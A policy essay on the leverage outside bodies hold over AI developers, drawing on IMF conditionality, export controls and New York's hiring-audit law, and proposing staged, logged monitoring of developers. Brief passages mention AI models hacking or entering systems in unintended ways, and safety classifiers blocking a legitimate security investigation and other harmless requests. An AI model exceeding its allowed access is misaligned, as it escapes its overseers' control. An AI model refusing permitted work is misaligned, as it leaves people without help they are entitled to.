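In January 2024, the US government proposed a mild condition on access to computing power. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers' identities and report when one trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The rule never took effect, and the executive order behind the reporting duty has been revoked. A tougher rule of 19 November 2026 requires some overseas data centres to obtain a licence before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in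 China. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to comply, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The United States has no authority over how Moonshot trains its models in Beijing, but it does over the American chips that Moonshot rents abroad.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Moonshot has been trying to rent more in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. An analyst told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, W in the formula rises and this leverage shrinks permanently.

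The November rule restricts Moonshot because of where the company has its headquarters, and sets no safety conditions that Moonshot could meet to regain access. Officials could add such conditions through the case-by-case licences, for example by requiring a data centre to keep records of each large training run or to rent only to developers that accept outside tests. Until they do, it makes sense for Moonshot to look for other chips.

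### Insurers, investors and attorneys general

Insurers can demand precautions before they provide cover, as many did when they began requiring buyers of cyber insurance to use multi-factor authentication. With AI, insurers have so far seemed more inclined to avoid the risk than to set conditions. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from company policies. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims themselves. A company that can raise tens of billions of dollars can manage without an insurer, so insurers' terms are more likely to influence smaller AI firms and the businesses that use the models.

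Investors have more to withhold, but their conditions are seldom about safety. When SoftBank agreed in 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, it reserved the right to halve the sum if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which still controlled the business, and investors wanted to own shares in a more conventional company.

SoftBank's deadline strengthened the hand of two officials with very different aims. State attorneys general oversee charitable assets, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, its headquarters, not to oppose the change. After more than a year of talks, both announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not. Delaware's Kathy Jennings published her conditions, and California's Rob Bonta secured similar ones:

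- The non-profit keeps the power to appoint and remove the directors of the new for-profit company.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can require precautions, up to halting a model's release.
- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including the committee's chair, must have no seat on the company's board.
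- OpenAI must give notice before significant changes to its governance.

These conditions are unusual because they require an institution inside the developer as well as particular behaviour. The attorneys general gave up little by imposing them, and OpenAI could not easily find a more lenient state, since its charitable assets were already under their supervision. But a committee that can stop a release doesn't by itself tell on-call staff when to stop a test, the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The timing is also a weakness, because once the attorneys general had let the restructuring go ahead, they had nothing left to withhold and would have to go to court over a breach. Lenders reduce this problem by paying in instalments.

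### Publicity and voluntary pledges

Anyone with information can use publicity, including journalists, evaluators and former employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Within about a week OpenAI told them it would not enforce the agreements. This change was easy to make, and the people affected could see whether OpenAI had made it. Publicity is less effective at securing difficult changes that outsiders cannot check, and evaluators who rely on the developer for access may hesitate to use it.

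Voluntary pledges depend almost entirely on this kind of pressure. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

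- controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both and makes sure that faults are repaired.

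On paper, this is nearly all the local institutions a developer needs. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that turning the steps into law over time might make sense. But the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose how demanding its audit will be. Some companies have since signed contracts with evaluators.

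The Accord has no legal force, and breaking it has no formal consequence. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that he was considering a ten-member oversight committee, but does not name members or describe its powers. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

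In July 2023 the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced similar promises on safety, security and trust, as a step towards an executive order and legislation. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used public disclosures to score 16 companies that had made these promises. The companies averaged just over half of the possible marks overall but 17% on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 scored zero. These scores probably understate how well the companies kept their promises, because companies do not publish everything they do, particularly about security. Even so, outsiders could confirm little two years after the announcement.

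Other laws can give a pledge some force. Consumer protection law forbids companies to deceive customers, so a signatory that advertised an audit it had never commissioned could face a claim. A developer that copied the four layers into its frontier framework would also bring them under SB 53's penalties. A state official or a large customer could ask a developer to do this without new legislation.

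### When there is somewhere else to go

Many borrowers have avoided a lender's conditions by finding another source of credit. In 2006 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without the demands for economic liberalisation that came with Western loans. Ethiopia accepted, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. Sharma (2026) adds in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power through the deal that it later had to split the follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei.

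Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, offer AI customers a similar escape. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July break-in with leading American models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). The new classifier that Anthropic built to get Fable back on sale also blocks more harmless requests than the old one did. Each such condition makes open-weight models a little more attractive to some legitimate users.

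Uren cites a UK AI Security Institute report that put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind the frontier. An outside body that restricts a dangerous ability in closed models can therefore expect to delay its spread by months, unless it also has leverage over open-weight developers. The delay may still be worthwhile, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems.

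Published weights cannot be recalled. Sharma observes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through the government's own purchasing, such as the order to remove DeepSeek from Pentagon systems within 30 days. By mid-October 2026 the United States had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer for copying American models, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Outside bodies still have leverage over the next model, because its developer needs chips and often wants paying customers. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, so it has revenue abroad to protect. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

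A foreign developer's own government usually has the most power over it. In October 2026 China proposed new export controls on AI technologies and immediately began requiring companies to register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). An outside body that wants a Chinese developer to meet a condition may get further by persuading the Chinese government to adopt it than by threatening the company.

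Outside bodies can also narrow a developer's alternatives by acting together or by controlling the shared supplier. The American rules of November 2026 require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt American companies' data centres there (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). A developer renting chips in those countries will increasingly have to use American cloud companies, which Washington can instruct more easily.

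### Choosing among them

A designer can start with the last two columns of the table, because leverage isn't worth using if the developer can avoid it or if it doesn't suit the condition.

| Leverage | Who holds it | Speed | Cost to the holder | Developer's way out | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | Regulators, above all the EU | Days for an urgent order, months for a full case | Residents lose the service; trade retaliation | Leave a small market; publish the weights | Lasting duties on any developer that wants the customers |
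| Export controls | The developer's home government | Hours | Lost sales, lawsuits, an opening for foreign rivals | Almost none for a domestic developer | A specific, urgent fault that the developer can repair |
| Government contracts | Purchasing agencies | Weeks if written into a tender; a blacklisting can take months in court | Loss of a useful product | Sell to other customers | Terms for the government's own use |
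| Computing power | Cloud companies, and governments that regulate them | Months | Lost rent; faster growth of foreign chips | Own data centres, other countries, domestic chips | Records of large training runs; developers abroad |
| Insurance | Insurers | At each renewal | Lost premiums | Pay claims from its own funds | Smaller developers and business users |
| Investors' terms | Large investors | At each funding round | A missed investment | Other investors, when money is plentiful | Governance changes that investors also want |
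| Approval of a corporate change | Attorneys general and other authorities whose consent the change needs | A year or more, and only once | Low | Drop the change | Building a board committee or another internal institution |
| Publicity | Anyone with evidence | Days | Low, apart from lost access | Wait for attention to pass | Cheap repairs that outsiders can check |
| Voluntary pledge | Nobody, unless another law applies | None | Almost none | Ignore it | A first draft of a later rule or contract |

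## Releasing benefits in stages, as lenders do

Once the attorneys general let OpenAI restructure, they had nothing left to withhold. To avoid the same position, the IMF pays most of its loans in instalments, called tranches, and reviews the borrower's conduct before each one. Argentina's current loan shows the main difficulty with this method, because the government has missed important targets and the Fund has kept paying.

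### An IMF programme, step by step

The loan, worth about $20 billion over 48 months, dates from April 2025. It was Argentina's 23rd deal with the Fund, according to Reuters' *Argentina reaches IMF staff deal, opening door to $1 billion* (2026). The central bank did not have enough dollars to pay the country's foreign debts and steady the peso.

An IMF programme starts when the Fund's staff negotiate with the borrower's finance ministry and central bank. The government puts its promises in a letter of intent, and the Fund's Executive Board, which represents the member countries, votes on the loan. The IMF's guide to conditionality distinguishes four kinds of condition.

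| Condition | What it is | If the government misses it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior action | A step to take before the Board approves a loan or completes a review | No approval until the government takes it | Honduran banks apply rules on identifying customers (a World Bank condition) |
| Quantitative performance criterion | A measurable target for something the authorities control | The Board must grant a waiver before it pays | Argentina's net foreign reserves at the end of 2025 |
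| Indicative target | A number that staff track, often where forecasts are uncertain | Staff weigh it in the review, and no waiver is necessary | A minimum for Argentina's social benefits |
| Structural benchmark | A reform that is hard to express as a number | Staff weigh it in the review, and no waiver is necessary | Closing 31 Argentine funds outside the budget |

On each test date, the staff compare the borrower's figures with the targets and report to the Board, which decides whether to release the next tranche. A missed performance criterion should stop the money. But the Board can waive the criterion if it believes the programme will still succeed, for example because the miss was small or temporary, or because the government is already correcting it.

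Argentina needed a waiver at its first review because, by mid-June 2025, it had missed its target for net international reserves, roughly the foreign currency a central bank holds minus what it has borrowed or keeps for others. IMF (2025) announced in July that the Board had still completed the review. The full title of the staff report, IMF's *Argentina* (2025), lists requests for a waiver, a new payment schedule and modified criteria.

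The second miss was much larger, with net reserves $10 billion below the minimum at the end of 2025, according to the IMF's *Staff Report for the 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026). Households and companies had rushed to buy dollars before the October elections, and the authorities sold reserves to meet the demand. The staff also blamed earlier delays in building up reserves, which were the government's choice rather than bad luck.

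The rest of the results were better. The government comfortably met its budget criterion and exceeded the social benefits target. It closed 29 of the 31 funds, while lawsuits held up the other two. Congress passed a balanced budget, but without the multi-year plan the Fund wanted. The government met the other benchmarks due by then, though several required only a plan or a report.

The staff recommended a waiver because the central bank had begun buying dollars every day and had bought about $7.5 billion since January. They also proposed lowering the reserves target for June 2026 to allow for the shortfall. The Board agreed on 21 May and released about $1 billion.

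In October, IMF staff and Argentina agreed on the third review. Argentina had met the June reserves target after the Fund relaxed it, but its budget surplus before interest payments in the first half of the year was 6.29 trillion pesos, short of the 6.86 trillion target, according to iProfesional's *El FMI aprobó la tercera revisión del acuerdo con Argentina* (2026). The full-year target had already fallen from 2.2% of output to 1.4%, according to Morales (2026) in *The IMF Third Review of Argentina Will Test a Fiscal Target*. The next tranche was expected to be about $900 million, with the Board voting in early December, more than five months after the June test date, according to The Rio Times' *IMF and Argentina Agree on Four Measures* (2026).

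One can defend these decisions. The central bank had bought some $16 billion by late October, so the correction that justified the second waiver was real. The Fund's 2002 guidelines, which still apply, let it set conditions on outcomes or on actions. A reserves target is a condition on an outcome, and a government that acts sensibly can still miss it when voters panic. But a government that has had two waivers for the same target has little reason to fear missing it a third time. By May 2026, thirteen months into a four-year programme, the Fund had also paid out three quarters of the loan, leaving only a quarter to withhold.

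### The Fund's reviews of its own conditions

Ecuador's government also asked for waivers at its fifth review, as the title of IMF's *Ecuador* (2026) shows. The Fund has worried about the practice for decades. In 2002 IMF staff admitted that some of the guidance, including the part on waivers, had been "interpreted so loosely as to have lost much of its force". In 2005 IMF reviewers found that programmes were breaking down permanently less often, but the Board was waiving missed structural criteria as often as before, sometimes simply to give governments more time.

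The Fund later abolished structural performance criteria. *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, counts this among the most important changes of that decade. Since then, a government that misses a reform has not needed a waiver. This spares weak administrations from losing a loan over a late law, but it also makes reforms easier to neglect.

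The IMF's most recent review of its lending programmes covered 132 programmes approved between 2018 and 2024, according to its *2026 Review of Program Design and Conditionality* (2025). The Board concluded the review in September 2026. The IMF says its proposals would make programmes more realistic, better suited to each country, more flexible when shocks occur, more focused on the most important reforms and more lasting in their results. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) criticises the decision because it would let the Fund demand large spending cuts at the start of a programme, but welcomes the Board's promise to consider how cuts affect rich and poor people. Bretton Woods Project's *The IMF Review of Conditionality* (2026) records that researchers at a forum in April had questioned whether the Fund was learning from its own evidence.

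Targets that a government can reach make the Fund's threats more credible because they require fewer waivers. Flexibility after a shock makes those threats less credible unless the Fund can show that the shock occurred.

### How often borrowers complied

In the 1980s the World Bank and the IMF began to attach many more conditions to their loans, asking governments to free prices, sell state companies and open up to trade. By the late 1990s two British economists had concluded that the conditions had mostly failed. One of them, Tony Killick, counted 305 IMF programmes between 1979 and 1993 and found that 53% were not completed. In *Aid and the Political Economy of Policy Change* (1998), he and his co-authors studied 21 borrowing countries and argued that conditions failed because governments cared more about their own supporters than about the lender's reward, and had learned that lenders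 seldom punished a breach for long.

Paul Collier's example in *The Failure of Conditionality* (1997) is Kenya, whose government sold the same agricultural reform to the World Bank four times in fifteen years and reversed it after each payment. Collier thought that aid had little to do with whether governments chose to reform.

In *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?* (2000), David Dollar and Jakob Svensson studied 272 World Bank programmes, about a third of which the Bank's evaluators had judged failures. They tested whether the result depended on the country's politics or on things the Bank controlled, such as the number of conditions and the staff time spent on preparation and supervision.

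A few political facts predicted a programme's outcome correctly about 75% of the time. Elected governments did better, while political instability, deep ethnic divisions and long-serving leaders were associated with failure. Predicting success every time would have been right in about two cases out of three, so the gain in accuracy is useful but modest. Dollar and Svensson found that the Bank's own effort had no effect, even after they corrected for its practice of sending more staff to programmes already in trouble, which makes supervision look harmful in a simple comparison. They advised the Bank to look for governments that already wanted to reform.

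Ivanova, Mayer, Mourmouras and Anayiotos (2003) found much the same at the IMF in *What Determines the Implementation of IMF-Supported Programs?*. They examined 170 programmes approved between 1992 and 1998, measuring whether each programme broke down for good, how much of the promised money the Fund paid, and how many conditions the government met. Powerful special interests, instability, divided governments and inefficient civil services all weakened programmes, while neither the Fund's effort nor the number of conditions mattered much.

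One of those measures depends on how much money the lender pays out, a flaw that designers of staged benefits should avoid. The lender decides that amount, so a lender that waives every breach will score very well, and the Argentine programme would score well.

Both studies measured how hard the lender worked and how much it asked for, but not what would have happened if it had reliably stopped paying, so neither shows that threats are useless. Killick's explanation, that governments did not expect lasting punishment, is consistent with all of these results.

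Later compliance figures depend on the type of condition and on who assesses compliance. U4, a research centre on corruption, cites a World Bank review of 916 prior actions from 2015 to 2020, in which the Bank's own teams judged that 76% "achieved at least partial results". U4 also reports IMF estimates that borrowers met benchmarks on money laundering and terrorist financing less often than governance benchmarks in general, though more often in 2019–21 than in 2015–17. It cites research suggesting that the IMF favours conditions a government can fulfil in one or two years, the usual length of a programme, although courts and regulators take much longer to build. A lender can accurately record such a condition as met even when the institution behind it barely works.

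### Ownership

Lenders concluded that a programme works when the borrower wants it, which they called ownership. In the Fund's usage, a government owns a programme when its responsible officials willingly take charge of the policies because they think them achievable and in the country's interest. Johnson and Wasty (1993), in *Borrower Ownership of Adjustment Programs and the Political Economy of Reform*, had rated 81 World Bank operations for ownership, using signs such as who proposed the reform and how far leaders defended it in public. Ownership and results matched in about three quarters of cases.

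But the ratings came after the programmes had run. A government that has finished its reforms easily looks committed, and any failure can be blamed on a lack of ownership. Before a loan, every government that needs the money has reason to sound committed. The Fund's staff cannot observe a minister's intentions, and the minister who signs may not be in office a year later.

Prior actions are a partial answer because they give the lender evidence instead of assurances. Suppose a committed government will carry out a first reform for any loan worth more than 1 to it, because it wanted the reform anyway. An uncommitted government needs a loan worth more than 4, because the reform angers its backers. If the loan is worth 3, only the committed government will act, so the lender learns which kind it is dealing with. If the loan is worth 5, both will act and the test fails. The test also fails if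 the uncommitted government can undo the reform after payment, since it might then act for any loan worth more than perhaps 1. Kenya passed this kind of test several times. Good prior actions are therefore hard to reverse, and the benefit that depends on them should not be too large.

A more basic objection is that a government with complete ownership of a reform needs no conditions. Conditions can make a difference only when opinion inside the government is divided, or when its promises need outside support to be believed. For example, a finance minister who wants a reform can use the lender's demand against colleagues who don't want it.

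### Why lenders pay after a breach

Suppose that a borrower has just missed a target. Withholding the tranche costs the lender 6 now, since the borrower may default on older loans and the lender's member governments may object. Paying costs it only 2 now, because some money supports a policy that is not happening. But payment also tells the borrower that a missed target is harmless, and the lender loses future compliance worth 10. It suffers that loss only if it deals with the borrower again, which has a chance r. The full cost of paying is therefore 2 + 10r, and the lender should withhold only if

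6 < 2 + 10r, which means r > 0.4.

A lender will pay if it expects never to deal with the borrower again, and also if it sees a one-in-three chance of dealing with it again. The chance at which the lender would refuse to pay depends on the other numbers.

| Situation | Cost of withholding | Cost of paying now | Future compliance at stake | The lender withholds if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 2 | 10 | r is above 0.4 |
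| Default would endanger large older loans | 11 | 2 | 10 | r is above 0.9 |
| The tranche is smaller | 3 | 2 | 10 | r is above 0.1 |
| The borrower already expects leniency | 6 | 2 | 3 | Never |

After 23 deals with Argentina, the Fund can assume r is close to 1, and in the starting case it would clearly withhold. But Argentina owes the Fund more than $57 billion, or 34.5% of the Fund's outstanding lending, according to MercoPress (2026). Once the cost of withholding exceeds 12, no value of r is high enough to justify it. The United States, the Fund's largest shareholder, also had a stake in Argentina's stability because the US Treasury had agreed to a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank in October 2025.

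In the last row, the lender gets stuck. It has often been lenient and has little reputation left to protect, so it loses least by being lenient each time. Having other borrowers can help it escape this pattern. If they would also take advantage of a lender that gives in, and the lender would lose another 3 as a result whatever happens with the first borrower, the threshold in the starting case falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

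Randall Stone, a political scientist, found that the length of a punishment matters more than how often the lender imposes one. In *Lending Credibility* (2002), a study of the former communist countries, he showed that the IMF suspended loans to countries important to the United States about as often as loans to other countries, but restored them sooner. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004) reached a similar conclusion about African countries with close ties to powerful donors. If a government gains 5 by breaking a condition and loses 1 for each month without the loan, a suspension must last more than five months to deter it. If the lender restores the loan after three months, the government is still better off than if it had complied.

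### Russia in the 1990s

Russia is Stone's main example of a borrower too important to punish. Its best results came in 1995, under a loan of about $6.8 billion with monthly reviews and payments, when inflation fell from about 18% a month in January to about 3% in December. In March 1996 the Fund approved a further loan of about $10 billion, which Western governments openly supported. A presidential election was three months away, and Boris Yeltsin risked losing to the Communist candidate. The Russian government then spent heavily and collected little tax. The Fund delayed payments more than once but always resumed them. In July 1998 it led a rescue package of about $22.6 billion and paid out $4.8 billion at once. Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on domestic debt on 17 August.

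Stone argues that the Fund's threats had little effect because Russian officials and foreign investors both believed the West would not let Russia fail. An archival article published in 2026 questions whether the Fund imposed the policy at all. If it did not, the case is weaker evidence about poor enforcement, because Russian leaders would have been abandoning their own plan. The success of 1995 fits either account, since monthly payments gave the Fund frequent chances to stop paying, and some senior Russian officials wanted lower inflation anyway.

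Neither reading supports tightening the conditions alone. If Stone is right, Western governments would have had to let the Fund enforce its conditions during an election they cared about. If the Russians chose the policy, the Fund could have done more by helping the officials who favoured it than by threatening the government as a whole.

### A staged programme for an AI developer

The following example programme uses invented numbers. The developer from the first section, which keeps no log of what its models do, rents 10,000 advanced chips. It wants 40,000 more and also wants to sell its next model. A regulator controls both benefits, and the cloud company may add chips only with the regulator's approval.

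| Stage | What the developer gets | What it must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Another 10,000 chips; the new model for a small group of its own staff | A named person who can halt any test; saved records of every agent's actions; an outside check that the test environment has no internet connection |
| Month 3 | Another 10,000 chips; use of the model by all staff | Records cover 95% of agent runs; an incident team is at work |
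| Month 6 | Another 10,000 chips; up to 50 vetted customers | Records cover 99% of runs; the team finds at least 8 of 10 incidents that an outside tester has staged |
| Month 12 | The last 10,000 chips; general sale from the developer's own servers | The same results in two successive reviews; the board has acted on a bad report |

The first row contains prior actions. The percentages and the staged incidents are performance criteria, and the incident team is a structural benchmark. The number of real incidents should be only an indicative figure, because a developer that loses chips for finding incidents will stop looking for them.

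Publishing the model's weights isn't on the list. It would need a separate decision, because the regulator could not take the benefit back.

Waivers need their own public rules. The regulator could waive a missed target once, after publishing its reasons and checking that the developer had begun the repair. It could not also lower that target in the same review, which the Fund did for Argentina. A second miss in a row would send the developer back one stage until it had passed two reviews, to prevent the quick return that Stone found. The rules have to be public because the Fund's money also stops in principle unless the Board acts to continue it, and the Board usually does.

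The finding about credibility carries over most directly, because it depends more on the enforcer's interests than on whether the borrower is a state. Cloud companies that have invested in a developer, and governments that rely on its models, would lose a lot by withholding benefits. Small stages reduce that loss, but they also make each stage worth less to the developer, and each must be worth more than what the developer gives up by complying. That is a reason to hold back general sale, the most valuable benefit, until last. Argentina got most of its loan early because it needed the dollars quickly, but a developer can more easily wait.

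The evidence on domestic politics applies to companies with some adjustment. Here it matters whether the people who run research and products accept the condition, and a regulator can look for signs of this in budgets and in how the company handled earlier warnings. Dollar and Svensson's advice to choose willing borrowers is harder to follow, since a regulator must deal with every developer in its market. Requiring prior actions can help identify the willing developers, because unwilling ones will be slow to take them. A developer can easily drop a written policy once the chips arrive, but a contract with an outside tester that it cannot end without the regulator's consent is more like an irreversible reform.

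The finding that the lender's effort made no difference is the least certain to apply to AI developers. It concerned staff who prepared and supervised loans for whole governments, while an engineer who helps a company connect its logging system has a much narrower job. A developer that lacks only the skill to connect the system might benefit a great deal from that help.

A regulator has two practical advantages over a lender. A lender cannot easily recover money that a government has spent, but a cloud company can switch off chips, and a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. These steps cannot undo what users have already done with the model or take away the benefit of a finished training run. The regulator can also review more often. Argentina's third review took more than five months from test date to vote, and a developer may have replaced the model under review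 by then. Monthly reviews, like Russia's in 1995, would suit AI better if the regulator has enough staff to read the results.

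## Writing conditions that cannot be met on paper alone

Frequent reviews help only if a developer cannot pass them with paperwork alone. Lenders have seen governments adopt every law and office a programme asked for while public services stayed as bad as before. Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock (2017) describe such governments in *Building State Capability* and popularised the term "isomorphic mimicry" in development work. In biology, mimicry includes harmless snakes that predators avoid because they have the bright bands of a venomous species. Similarly, a weak state can copy a procurement law or an anti-corruption commission from a country where it works and continue to receive donor money.

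Outside pressure encourages compliance on paper because it is much quicker to check that a rule or institution exists than that it works. A lender can confirm in an afternoon that a parliament has passed a procurement law, but it may need years to learn whether officials buy things more honestly. Its staff therefore prefer what they can confirm before the programme ends, such as the plans and laws required by many IMF structural benchmarks. A minister also takes less risk by copying an approved model than by trying something unfamiliar, since nobody will blame him for following best practice.

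Government nurses in Rajasthan, India, were often missing from village health centres. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a scheme in which a charity checked attendance with machines that stamped the date and time, and the health administration agreed to dock the pay of the worst absentees. In the first months, nurses at the monitored centres were present roughly 60% of the time, against about 30% elsewhere. After sixteen months the difference had disappeared, because the administration had let nurses claim more and more "exempt days" for meetings and other duties. These days did not count as absences, so the scheme would have looked like a success to anyone who saw only the number of unexcused absences.

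The idea of mimicry is easy to overuse. A new agency usually has a law and an office before it does much work, so an outsider who visits in the first year may mistake it for a fake one. A better test is whether the agency does more in its third year than in its first.

### Four types of condition

Suppose a regulator wants the developer without a log to start monitoring its models. It could require the developer to adopt a document, create an office, perform an action or reach a result.

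| Type | Example | How an outsider checks it | How a developer could fake it | Risk of an honest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt a document | Publish a monitoring policy | Read it, in an hour | Copy another company's policy | Almost none |
| Create an office | Appoint a monitoring team | Look at payroll and interview staff, in days | Give the title to people who have other work | Some, if specialists are scarce |
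| Perform an action | Save and review a record of every test | Sample the records, in weeks and with inside access | Save records that nobody reads | Some, for example after a computer failure |
| Reach a result | Detect most of the incidents that an outsider stages | Run the trial, at some expense | Learn what the trial looks like and prepare for it | Considerable, because luck matters |

Conditions on results are the hardest to satisfy with paperwork, and they leave the developer free to choose its method. But a developer can miss one through bad luck, as Argentina arguably did with its reserves. It can also fake results. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. AI adds a further difficulty, because evaluations that reliably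 measure what assessors want them to are notoriously difficult to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026).

Requiring a developer to avoid rare disasters is a poor condition, because a careless developer may go years without one. It makes more sense to require precautions and then test them by simulating the disaster. Documents are still useful, because an outsider needs a written promise to compare with the developer's conduct, but a condition should never require documents alone.

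### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has the fullest record of any AI case. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two delays. It covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, ranks or classifies people and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

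The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If the tool passes 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30 divided by 50, or 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and the department's guidance says employers need not act on the result, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

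For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Eleven employers in the sample had posted both.

These numbers do not show that 373 employers broke the law. Some use no such software, some may have emailed their notices to applicants, and the sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. The study lists seven explanations for a missing audit, some innocent and some not, and an outsider cannot tell which one applies to a given employer. It calls this "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

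### Why the audits did not appear

The main reason is that each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore rent the same software but have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company reported that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but used them elsewhere, so the law did change that company's conduct, though perhaps not in the way the council had hoped.

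Publishing a bad result can also cost more than publishing nothing. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while an audit showing a ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The published audits are consistent with this, since only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors believed that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that. One employer took down an audit with low ratios before the study began, perhaps to hide the result or perhaps because it had stopped using the tool.

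The law also puts the duty on employers, most of whom rent the software from a vendor, so neither the employer nor its auditor usually has access to the underlying model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Enforcement could have made up for some of this, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints from job applicants, who seldom know that a program rejected them. According to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), the department received two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025.

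The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed those two years and in December 2025 called the department's enforcement "ineffective". The auditors called the city's public hotline posing as complainants, and 75% of their calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in matters such as the auditor's independence and the data behind the figures. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could call on the city's technology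 office, but its reviewers had used neither.

Those 32 companies had all published something, and the department took their names from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. Nobody had checked the far larger group that had published nothing.

In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time explained that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources. The regulator itself lacked capacity, in the sense used earlier for developers. It may have lacked will too. Timko and Schmidt report that the department agreed in full to 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations beyond complaints, study why complaints were so rare, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

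Accounts differ on whether the department had the power to do more. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives it no authority to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors found proactive enforcement is allowed. The department's general power to issue subpoenas makes the auditors' reading more plausible.

### What has changed since

The department is stronger than it was. Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and that in September Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October the department proposed a rule to stop companies escaping liability by blaming their technology. As a law firm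 with clients to warn, WilmerHale has some reason to stress the danger, but the new posts and the division are directly relevant to the comptroller's criticisms.

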